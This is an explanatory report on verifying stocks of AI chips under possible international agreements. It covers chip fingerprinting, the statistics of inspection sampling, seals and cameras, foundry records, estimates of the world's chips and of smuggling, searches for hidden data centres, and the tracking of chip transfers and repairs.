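Chips of the same design also differ slightly because of microscopic variations in manufacturing that even the manufacturer cannot control (*Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, 2026). A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, turns these differences into a fingerprint. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, found usable fingerprints in the shared memory of Nvidia GPUs, but not in several other components they tested. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) fingerprints GPUs by their speed instead. Its program makes a GPU draw a set of points and gives some of the GPU's execution units a much slower calculation than the rest. The total time depends on the slow units, so repeating the test with the slow calculation on different units produces a pattern for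 that GPU.

These readings vary with temperature, voltage and ageing. *PDF* (2026), a paper on linking AI models to particular hardware, says that 1% to 5% of the bits in a fingerprint can change between readings of the same device. For a 256-bit fingerprint, that is up to about 13 bits. Two unrelated chips would differ in about half their bits, or 128, so inspectors could accept anything under 40 differences as a match and seldom be wrong. However, real fingerprints are less varied than their length suggests. In the paper's example, a 10-bit fingerprint may distinguish only about 256 devices instead of 1,024.

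*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recording each chip's fingerprint before sale and checking it again afterwards. This would work for new chips. Inspectors could fingerprint chips already in data centres at the first inspection, which would let them recognise the same chips later but would not prove that the chips were genuine when first recorded.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. The number of chips attested then matters more than the number of labels read, because if a provider's fake labels are perfect, 299 label checks will find none of its fake chips, however many there are.

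### How many chips to check

Let N be the number of entries on the list and M the number that are false, meaning that the chip is missing or is not what the list claims. If inspectors pick an entry at random, the chance that it is sound is 1 − M/N. The chance that n picks in a row are all sound is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. If they want a probability p of finding at least one false entry, they need:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

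Here ln is the natural logarithm, and n is rounded up to a whole chip. For the provider's list of 100,000 and a detection probability of 95%, the results are:

| False entries | Share of the list | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed depends almost entirely on the share of entries that are false. A list of 1,000,000 with 1,000 false entries also needs 2,995 checks, since the share is again 0.1%. Sampling is therefore best suited to finding large shortfalls. The 8,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year are 0.8% of a national stock of a million, so 373 checks across the country would probably find at least one of them missing. A regulator who cares about ten missing chips would do better to check the whole list.

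The formula allows for inspectors picking the same entry twice. Baker, who uses a version of it, notes that this slightly overstates the number of checks needed. The overstatement is tiny for 1,000 false entries but grows as they become rarer. With ten false entries, inspectors who never repeat a chip need about 25,900 checks instead of 29,956. With one, the formula gives nearly 300,000 checks on a list of 100,000, although checking 95,000 different chips would be enough.

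Two other assumptions can make the formula too optimistic. The first is that an inspector recognises every false entry he picks. If he misses half of them, the effective M/N halves and the 299 checks become 598. The second is that the picks are independent. Chips come in servers, and a provider that had removed chips would probably have removed whole servers, so the inspectors have to pick 299 servers. If they opened only 38 and read all eight chips in each, they would get 304 readings, but with 1% of the servers false, the chance of finding a false one would be only about 32%.

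A clean result means that a list with 1,000 or more false entries would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the list is 95% likely to be accurate. A provider with 50 false entries would pass a 299-chip inspection about 86% of the time.

Inspectors draw the sample only from chips the provider declared, so they can use it to test whether the list is correct but not whether it is complete. The sample would not include an undeclared chip even if that chip were in the next hall.

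Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a more ambitious use of sampling: catching forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally save a trace of the model they were training, which AI chips do not do today. Inspectors would confirm a selected chip's serial number, which also shows that the owner has not secretly resold it, then read the traces and look for signs of tampering. In this scheme, M is slightly less than the number of chips that took part in the run, because some of them would not have saved a trace.

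Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ operations. The run would need roughly 1,300 chips to finish in 30 days. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. Stretching the run over more months would hardly help a cheat avoid detection, because the run would need fewer chips but each would face more rounds of sampling.

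### Searching the building for unlisted chips

Baker distinguishes three kinds of inspection. In a *diversion inspection*, inspectors ask to see the chips on the list. In an *undeclared-item inspection*, they check whether all the chips in a building are on the list. In a *tampering inspection*, they examine a random sample of chips for unauthorised changes, which is useful only if the chips have features worth disabling, such as a secure identifier or Shavit's training traces. Inspectors could carry out all three in one visit, but a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

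An unlisted chip may be easiest to hide in an ordinary rack, among thousands of listed chips. Inspectors therefore count the chips in the hall and also choose random positions from the rack map, read the identifier of the chip at each position and look it up in the declared inventory. The same formula applies with the roles reversed. If the halls contain 101,000 chips and 1,000 are unlisted, checking 302 random positions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. The lookups would also expose a one-for-one swap of an unlisted chip for a listed one, which a count alone would miss.

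Chips could also be in a room that supposedly has none, such as an office or a battery room. Inspectors would have to look inside these rooms, and Baker suggests leaving unattended cameras there between visits. To find secret rooms, he borrows the nuclear practice of *design information verification*, in which an operator submits its floor plans and inspectors compare them with the building during and after construction. In a data centre, cameras and microphones could later detect building work that the provider had not reported.

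A provider might also move unlisted chips around the building ahead of the search. To prevent this, inspectors have to watch the doors of rooms they have not yet reached and examine whatever comes out. In a building with 20 halls, watching the doors may take more people than checking the racks.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. This check works badly where old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers, share a building. The provider's 100,000 H100s would draw up to 70 megawatts. Another 1,000 hidden chips would add only 0.7 megawatts, and a change in workload could easily mask that increase.

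### Seals, cameras and simultaneous counts

A count shows only what was present on the day inspectors made it. To detect later changes, the IAEA uses its own cameras and sealed containers that show whether anyone has opened them. If the seals are intact and the recordings show no access, inspectors can rely on the earlier count. According to Baker, the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020.

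Seals would suit warehoused chips that nobody needs to touch for months. They are less practical on working racks, because technicians would break several a week while making repairs. The provider could log each broken seal and keep the failed chip for inspectors, but if the log became long, the inspectors would be relying on the provider's word again.

Cameras are better for working halls. Most data centres already have them, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips. Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to carry a cryptographic certificate, so that the provider cannot substitute another video source. They also want a second camera to watch each one and record any interference. They describe a nuclear monitoring system that adds laser scanners, which create an invisible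 curtain around stored items. Someone would have to deceive the cameras and the lasers at once to fool it.

The provider, in turn, worries that the cameras might be spying equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that each side vet such monitoring devices. The provider would scan them and take apart a random few. The inspectors would put the devices in enclosures that show any tampering and regularly examine a random sample.

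Live video could replace some visits. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, an employee of the provider walks through the halls with a camera while a remote inspector gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. They rate this less effective than a visit, partly because software can now generate convincing video in real time.

Avellar and Grunewald prefer another idea, in which the government would name a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Trained staff would examine them there, so nobody would have to enter the data centre. The deadline should be too short for an owner to bring chips back from another continent, but it may be long enough if they are just a few hours' drive away across a border. Because a sample contains so few of the missing chips, a smuggler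 might need to bring back only two or three. Avellar and Grunewald would require the owner to use a courier such as FedEx or DHL, which would at least create a record of where each parcel started.

Counting chips at different sites on the same day stops a provider from borrowing chips from one site to cover a shortage at another. This matters most where labels are easy to forge. If the counts were on different days, the provider could move a few hundred real chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, using forged labels to pass them off as the missing chips at each one.

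If the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over five sites, a sample of 299 means examining about 60 at each. Shavit expects one inspector to examine at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, so finishing in one day would take 15 inspectors per site. It would be cheaper to freeze chip movements at all five sites on the same morning and have three inspectors at each examine the sample over a week. The freeze matters more than the speed of counting, provided that someone watches the exits overnight.

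### Secrecy and downtime

Providers have good reasons to keep inspectors out, since a site visit can reveal how many chips a company has, how it connects them and perhaps who its customers are. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. They treat it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

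Arms inspectors have long worked under *managed access*, in which the inspected side limits what they can see but still lets them check what they came to check. Under START I, escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout, controlled their travel, and supplied or checked their equipment. A data centre could cover its network switches, turn off screens and clear a chip's memory before anyone connected to it. Shavit suggests that owners who want no foreign inspectors in the building could instead remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

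Counting chips requires much less access than checking what they are doing, because serial numbers don't reveal a customer's data. But some good inspection practices conflict with secrecy. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to upload photographs of the equipment, with the time and location, to a government database. That is reasonable for an exporter's own government, but a rival state's inspectors would probably have to leave the images on site under joint seal. Covering equipment to protect secrets also makes it harder to find unlisted chips, because a sheet that hides a network switch can also hide a server. Inspectors would need the right to lift a few covers at random.

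Baker is fairly optimistic that secrecy concerns can be overcome, because states have accepted more sensitive disclosures before. Nearly all have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. This comparison is persuasive for locations but weaker for the inside of a working data centre, where private companies store other people's confidential data. Baker says inspection methods that protect such data still need development.

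Downtime is easier to estimate. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, 299 examinations would take up 29,900 of the provider's 36.5 million chip-days a year, or 0.08%. A sample of 2,995 would take up 0.8%, which a large company would certainly notice. Reading labels or keys should cause far less downtime, because only the selected server has to pause.

An inspection can be much more disruptive than average if it interrupts a large training run, because thousands of chips work in step and stopping one can hold up all the others. Halting a run on 20,000 chips for an hour to examine a single server wastes 20,000 chip-hours. Inspectors could instead seal the selected server in place and read its chips at the next planned pause. For chips that have to leave the building, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the government lend replacements from a reserve.

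Baker estimates that inspectors would have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year worldwide. He assumes a global stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, a deliberately high figure, and one round of sampling a year with a 90% chance of detection. He also assumes that a serious violation needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, with the larger violation requiring fewer checks. By his rough count, the IAEA already examines about 165,000 seals and other items a year, so even the upper figure is only about three and a half times its present work. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, the checks would take 58 to 580 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

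Baker calls these calculations extremely rough, and they cover only the sampling of declared chips. The number of checks also depends heavily on the size of the stock and the size of the violation. If the world had 10 million chips instead of 2.5 billion, inspectors looking for 10,000 false entries would need only about 2,300 checks a year. But if better algorithms and faster chips made 1,000 chips enough for a serious violation, inspectors would need about 5.8 million checks a year for Baker's full stock of 2.5 billion.

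## Looking for chips that were never declared

To look for chips outside the declared sites, a regulator needs a total that does not come from the holders. It can then subtract every chip it can explain:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips verified − chips credibly retired

Suppose factory records show that the world has made 10,000,000 chips. Inspectors have verified 9,300,000 of them, and owners have certificates of destruction for another 400,000. The other 300,000 could be in a secret data centre, but they could also be in delivery lorries, in warehouses or with small owners. The regulator has to check these innocent explanations before accusing anyone.

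For a single country, "chips made" becomes domestic production plus imports minus exports, and the imports must include smuggled chips. Smuggling does not change the world total, but it does change which country's account a chip belongs in.

The remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so a small percentage error in those numbers can be as large as the remainder itself. If the production total in the example is wrong by up to 3% in either direction, the true remainder could be anything from zero to 600,000.

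### The foundry's record of its chips

The most accurate total would come from the foundries. TSMC probably keeps a list of the numbers it burns into its chips. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect this list from later changes by publishing a *Merkle root*, a short code calculated from the whole list.

The calculation uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same string. TSMC would hash each chip's number, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and continue until only one hash was left. For four chips A, B, C and D:

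root = hash( hash( hash(A) + hash(B) ) + hash( hash(C) + hash(D) ) )

Here + means writing one string after the other. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without revealing the numbers or the size of the batch. If somebody later deleted C from the database, the recalculated root would no longer match the published one. To prove that C was on the list, TSMC would need to show an inspector only two other hashes, those of D and of the pair A and B. For a list of a million chips, 20 hashes would be enough. Google's Chrome browser already uses the same method to check website certificates.

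nacicankaya is mainly worried about insiders. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing manufacturing secrets. An employee who can photograph secret files might also be able to delete 5,000 diverted chips from a production database. A published root would expose the deletion, and a root from before any dispute would be more credible than one from the middle of it.

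But the root only proves that the list has not changed. If TSMC had left 5,000 chips off from the start, the root would still match the false list. nacicankaya finds this scenario somewhat contrived, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments cared about it and keep TSMC's staff quiet. That argument is good for chips made several years ago but weaker for future batches, since anyone who expects an agreement on AI chips now has a reason to keep some out of the record. To expose the omission, an inspector would have to find a chip whose number was not on the list.

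The root would also cover only TSMC. Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC have their own factories, and a secret Chinese project would most likely use Chinese chips. A production list also doesn't identify the real customer. CNAS (2025) noted that TSMC was under investigation for its part in making chips for Huawei, which is under US sanctions. TSMC's list could include all of those chips and still not show who ended up with them.

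Finally, nacicankaya only assumes that TSMC keeps such a list, though a foundry needs similar records to track faults. The list would also include dies that the packager later rejected. For designs with two dies in each chip, it would have about two entries per chip.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Without factory records, analysts have to work from financial accounts. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Dividing this by two assumed prices gives:

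$89 billion ÷ $40,000 per chip ≈ 2.2 million chips

$89 billion ÷ $50,000 per chip ≈ 1.8 million chips

Both figures are too high because they treat all the revenue as payment for chips. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI computing, explains that Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes switches and cables. These made up 18% of it in one recent quarter. Subtracting that share leaves about $73 billion, or 1.5 to 1.8 million chips. The assumed prices are plausible for that quarter. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000 and reports that Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin.

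Nvidia's disclosures allow one good test of this method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (H100s and H200s) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell chip separately, so the actual number of Blackwell chips was 3 million. A regulator who took his figure literally would have searched for 3 million chips that did not exist. Epoch AI's revenue model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, possibly because the model assumed too high a price.

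Companies value unsold chips at cost rather than sale price, so their inventory figures are easy to misread. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while Huang said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If a manufacturer reported $1 billion of finished B200s, that would be about 156,000 chips, but dividing by a sale price of $35,000 would give only 29,000. Reported inventories usually also include unfinished chips and parts, which the accounts may not separate by model.

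A cloud provider's accounts show how much it has spent on equipment. Analysts price Nvidia's GB200 racks at about $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, so $10 billion of these racks could contain 204,000 to 278,000 chips. The equipment total may also include ordinary servers and power supplies, and it may leave out chips the provider leases. Old chips can keep running after their accounting value has fallen to zero.

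The delay between sale and use adds another error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until months later. At 2 million chips a quarter, a one-month delay means about 670,000 sold chips are not yet running.

Published accounts are still useful, because auditors check them and a company that falsifies them risks punishment by its own investors and courts. They are least useful for a secret state project, which publishes no accounts. Google publishes accounts but does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI has to infer the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

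### Estimates of the world stock

Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that AI chips sold in recent years totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Later figures point to about 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71%, and Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

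The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, sales in 2026 would add roughly 30 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to about 50 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 physical TPUs, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents.

These totals count sales since 2022 and do not subtract every chip that has failed. This matters little while sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, because chips more than three years old make up only about 1 ÷ 2.5³, or 6%, of everything sold. If growth slowed, old chips would make up a larger share, and the uncertainty about retirements would grow.

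Epoch AI gets its ranges by running a simulation many times, each time drawing random values for uncertain inputs such as prices and each buyer's share. It reports the median and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. The range for this one company's chips is 1.4 million wide, which is 175 times the 8,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year.

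A simulation does not catch bookkeeping mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the organization counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice until April, once under Oracle and once under "Other". This inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A government trying to find hidden chips could make the same kind of mistake, with worse consequences.

Epoch AI's estimates also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Epoch expects there to be far fewer of these than of Google's or Amazon's. Some of these companies also keep their chips in joint ventures, so the owner of a chip is not always its holder.

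Epoch AI has used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own production. China's share by location is about twice its share in the ownership data, but the two figures measure different things over different periods.

Converting to H100-equivalents can also make a large number of chips look small. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

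### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure comes from two separate calculations and would be about a third of China's total computing power.

One approach starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of this total. The larger is the prosecution of three men linked to Super Micro. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The same subtraction is used in an inventory account, and here it leaves a discrepancy of about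 50,000. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them did.

It then discounts the allegations for possible errors and scales them up for undetected smuggling, which gives a middle estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes that investigators and reporters have detected about 25% of the total, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If the known cases came to 200,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 2 million at a detection rate of 10%, 800,000 at 25% and 250,000 at 80%.

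The other calculation starts with sellers in China. Reporters found between 70 and 100 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales, generally about 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The middle result is 700,000 chips.

The combined range is narrower than either separate range because Epoch AI averages the two calculations. Averaging reduces error if the two calculations' errors are unrelated. But some cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

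Earlier estimates were lower, partly because there was less smuggling to count:

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips, perhaps low thousands | None given |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

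The first row comes from CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which called its figure a best guess. It warned that a concerted effort could bring in from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) announced the much higher estimate for 2024. CNAS blamed the uncertainty partly on the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget, which had shrunk in real terms while the bureau's duties grew.

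Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $40,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be 80,000 chips. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, but it does not prove it, because customs offices can also classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment started.

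This uncertainty would be a serious problem for an agreement with China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories. Adding the range for smuggled chips gives a total of 1.6 to 2.9 million. If China declared 1.5 million, outsiders could not tell whether it had left out 100,000 or 1.4 million.

### Finding a hidden data centre

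Inspectors can also search for the buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as a task of its own, separate from checking what known data centres are doing, and includes large scattered collections of chips in the search. Appendix D of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates the available methods by the size of the cluster. These are some of its ratings for one country checking another, with sizes in H100-equivalents:

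| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Interviews and informants | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
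| Black-market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| On-site inspection | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |

The ratings are MIRI's judgements, not test results, and some look generous. For governments searching their own territory, MIRI rates sales records as only somewhat useful at 100 chips and below. Foreign inspectors might get only samples of those records, so it is hard to see why they would do better.

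Electricity use is the hardest trace to hide at a large site. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. At 700 watts per H100, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, 10,000 would need 14, and 1,000 would need 1.4, a load that is easy to hide among ordinary factories. Supplying a large site takes transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible in satellite images too.

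A state could hide undeclared chips at a site that already uses a lot of power. An aluminium smelter with a 500-megawatt supply, for example, could shut down about 30% of its production and run 100,000 H100s on the electricity it saved. Its total consumption would not change, so only its metal output or a visit would reveal the chips. MIRI suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a data centre.

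Satellite images show a data centre's cooling equipment, substations and waste heat. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had used such images and building permits to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI has also estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, so the method can work without the owner's help. Much of the other 56% is probably in smaller or less documented buildings, so it is not necessarily secret. But as long as more than half the known stock has not been located, a hidden site does not stand out. Intelligence agencies have better images and could do more.

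*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. It argues that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, each of which can be small enough to escape notice, while the supply chain for chips remains narrow. MIRI would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, because it expects that even a classified government project will have bought its chips through a traceable channel. That seems likely for chips bought before anyone planned to hide them, but less likely if a state controls its own foundry.

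People may notice what images miss. A data centre needs electricians, cooling technicians, hardware suppliers and researchers. If n people know about a hidden site and each has the same independent chance q of reporting it:

chance that somebody reports = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 200 people know about the chips and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one does is 87%. That falls to 18% if each person's chance is 0.1%. A state can make each person less likely to report by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, and can reduce the number who know by telling most workers that the building is for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear.

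The draft treaty tries to raise q. It would ban retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any secrecy contract that stopped them from reporting, provide anonymous reporting channels, and offer asylum to them and their families. It does not offer payments, which MIRI notes could strengthen the incentive to report but might look to governments like paying citizens to betray their country.

A tip or a suspicious image can lead to a *challenge inspection*, a visit to an undeclared site. Under MIRI's draft, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, other countries could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they left. A day may be long enough to wipe computers or remove some chips, but not to remove the racks, cooling and power supply of a large data centre.

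A serious weakness of the procedure is that the treaty's governing council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but inspectors would still not know what was in the building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop them.

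Each country would also face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If intelligence agencies listed 500 equally suspicious buildings and one was a secret data centre, 20 visits would have a 4% chance of including it. If better evidence cut the list to 40, the chance would be 50%. The limit protects countries from harassment, but it makes these visits better suited to confirming a suspicion than to searching.

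### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a country both makes and imports chips. Regulators compile the following account in H100-equivalents. The errors are invented, although the 15% for domestic production roughly matches the gap between Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate and Nvidia's own figure.

| Entry | Best estimate | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | + 1,000,000 | ± 150,000 |
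| Recorded imports | + 3,000,000 | ± 90,000 |
| Smuggled imports | + 300,000 | ± 200,000 |
| Certified retirements | − 200,000 | ± 20,000 |
| Verified by inspectors | − 3,900,000 | ± 4,000 |
| Unaccounted | 200,000 | ± 266,000 |

If the errors are independent, some will cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(150,000² + 90,000² + 200,000² + 20,000² + 4,000²) ≈ 266,000

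The remainder could be anything from −66,000 to 466,000. A negative remainder would mean that one of the estimates was wrong. The account is therefore consistent with a country that has hidden nothing, but also with a hidden cluster larger than the biggest data centre of June 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 300,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, 466,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days.

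Even this range holds only if nobody is cheating. A government that wanted to hide chips could understate its factories' yield, its imports and its smuggling at the same time. The errors would then add up to 464,000 chips instead of cancelling, and the hidden stock could be as large as 664,000.

Better records would greatly reduce these errors. Suppose factory inspectors cut the production error to 20,000, matching identifiers cuts the import error to 3,000, and other countries' reports of which chips have disappeared cut the smuggling error to 50,000. The combined error then falls to about 58,000. If the remainder is still 200,000, regulators can be fairly sure that at least 142,000 H100-equivalents are somewhere they have not looked.

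But 58,000 is still about seven times the 8,000 H100s that could complete the same run in a year. To notice a cluster of 8,000 from the totals alone, regulators would need a combined error smaller than that, or about 0.2% of the country's stock. Most of the remaining error comes from smuggling, which factory inspections can't fix. This kind of check can therefore expose a secret project on the scale of a leading AI company, but not the smallest project that could train a large model.

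Regulators can narrow the remainder further by tracing individual chips. Suppose they trace 120,000 of the 200,000 to warehouses and small owners, and another 30,000 to broken servers that nobody had certified as scrap, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. If these were H100s in one building, they would draw about 70 megawatts, and regulators would have a good chance of finding the building with satellite images and electricity data. If a government had spread them over 50 buildings at 1.4 megawatts each, regulators would have to rely mostly on purchase records and informants.

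## Keeping the account accurate as chips move

A verified baseline goes out of date as soon as a factory ships new chips or a technician sends a broken server away for repair. Holders have to record each movement as it happens, and someone else has to be able to check the record. For AI chips, most of these checks are still ideas. No international inspector measures a chip factory's output or watches a provider destroy its old servers. Location tracking is further along, and in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some of its customers to use it.

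### New chips at the factory

A foundry can hide chips by understating its yield, so inspectors need measurements that do not rely on the foundry's own reports. For example, they can count passes through the lithography machines, which print the circuit on the wafer one layer at a time. If a design needs 15 passes through the foundry's most advanced machines, a foundry that declares 1,000 wafers a month should log 15,000 passes. If a sealed meter shows 16,500, the extra 1,500 passes are enough for 100 undeclared wafers, or 6,000 candidate dies at 60 per wafer.

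Some extra passes are legitimate, because engineers sometimes strip a badly printed layer and print it again. If they do this for 2% of passes, the foundry can attribute 300 extra passes to reprinting, which is enough to print 20 secret wafers. The meter would also have to record which pattern the machine was printing, since the same machines make phone processors.

A production meter can detect undeclared wafers but not a false yield, because a foundry that lies about its rejects still reports the right number of wafers. Purchases of materials can expose that lie at the packaging stage. Suppose a packager buys 250,000 stacks of memory and declares 40,000 finished chips with six stacks each. Those chips account for 240,000 stacks, and if the packager breaks 2% of what it buys, another 5,000 are scrap. The remaining 5,000 should be in the storeroom. If they are missing, they could be in 833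 undeclared chips. This check fails if the memory maker also falsifies its records. Purchases of blank wafers are less useful as a check, because a foundry uses them for many products and for tests.

Checks at the exits would catch boxes of chips that leave without paperwork. Under the INF Treaty, American monitors stayed at the Votkinsk missile plant for years and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. But an employee could carry 3,000 H100 dies out in a rucksack. Each die covers about 8 square centimetres and is less than a millimetre thick, so together they take up about two litres and weigh under 5 kilograms. A finished eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so exit checks would work better at server makers than at foundries.

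The best time to add a chip to the account is at its final test, when the manufacturer can read its identifier and knows that it works. Guards at the exit can then look up each chip and stop any that has no entry.

### Transfers, repairs and scrap

Suppose one provider sells 400 H100s to another. The seller first sends the regulator a notice with the 400 identifiers, both addresses and the name of the carrier. The 14 days' notice in MIRI's draft treaty would give the regulator time to check that the buyer exists and has room under its possession limit. As in the opening baseline, the seller is responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms that they arrived. The buyer should read every identifier and, if possible, switch each chip on and have it sign a random number. If the buyer confirms only 392, the other eight stay on the seller's account, and the seller has to find them.

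Time limits on shipping matter because nobody can count chips while they are in transit. If factories ship 2 million chips a quarter and each may spend ten days on the way, up to 220,000 are in transit at any moment. A limit of 30 days would triple that. A dishonest group of companies could also keep chips permanently in transit by sending them on as soon as they arrived. Baker's minimum holding period would prevent this, particularly if the buyer also had to show that the chips were running before it could resell them.

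Custody and ownership can change separately. A loan gives a server a new custodian but not a new owner, while a bank that repossesses a server may leave it where it is. The account needs an entry for either change, or its record of owners and custodians will gradually become inaccurate.

A repair should appear in the account as a shipment to the workshop and a later shipment back. Technicians often swap parts between servers, so a server's label may no longer match the chips inside, and the account has to track the chips themselves. Repairs also offer a convenient excuse for missing chips. A holder that has smuggled out 200 chips can tell an inspector that they are at the workshop. If the workshop has to confirm every chip it receives and keep its own account, the inspector can go there and check the claim.

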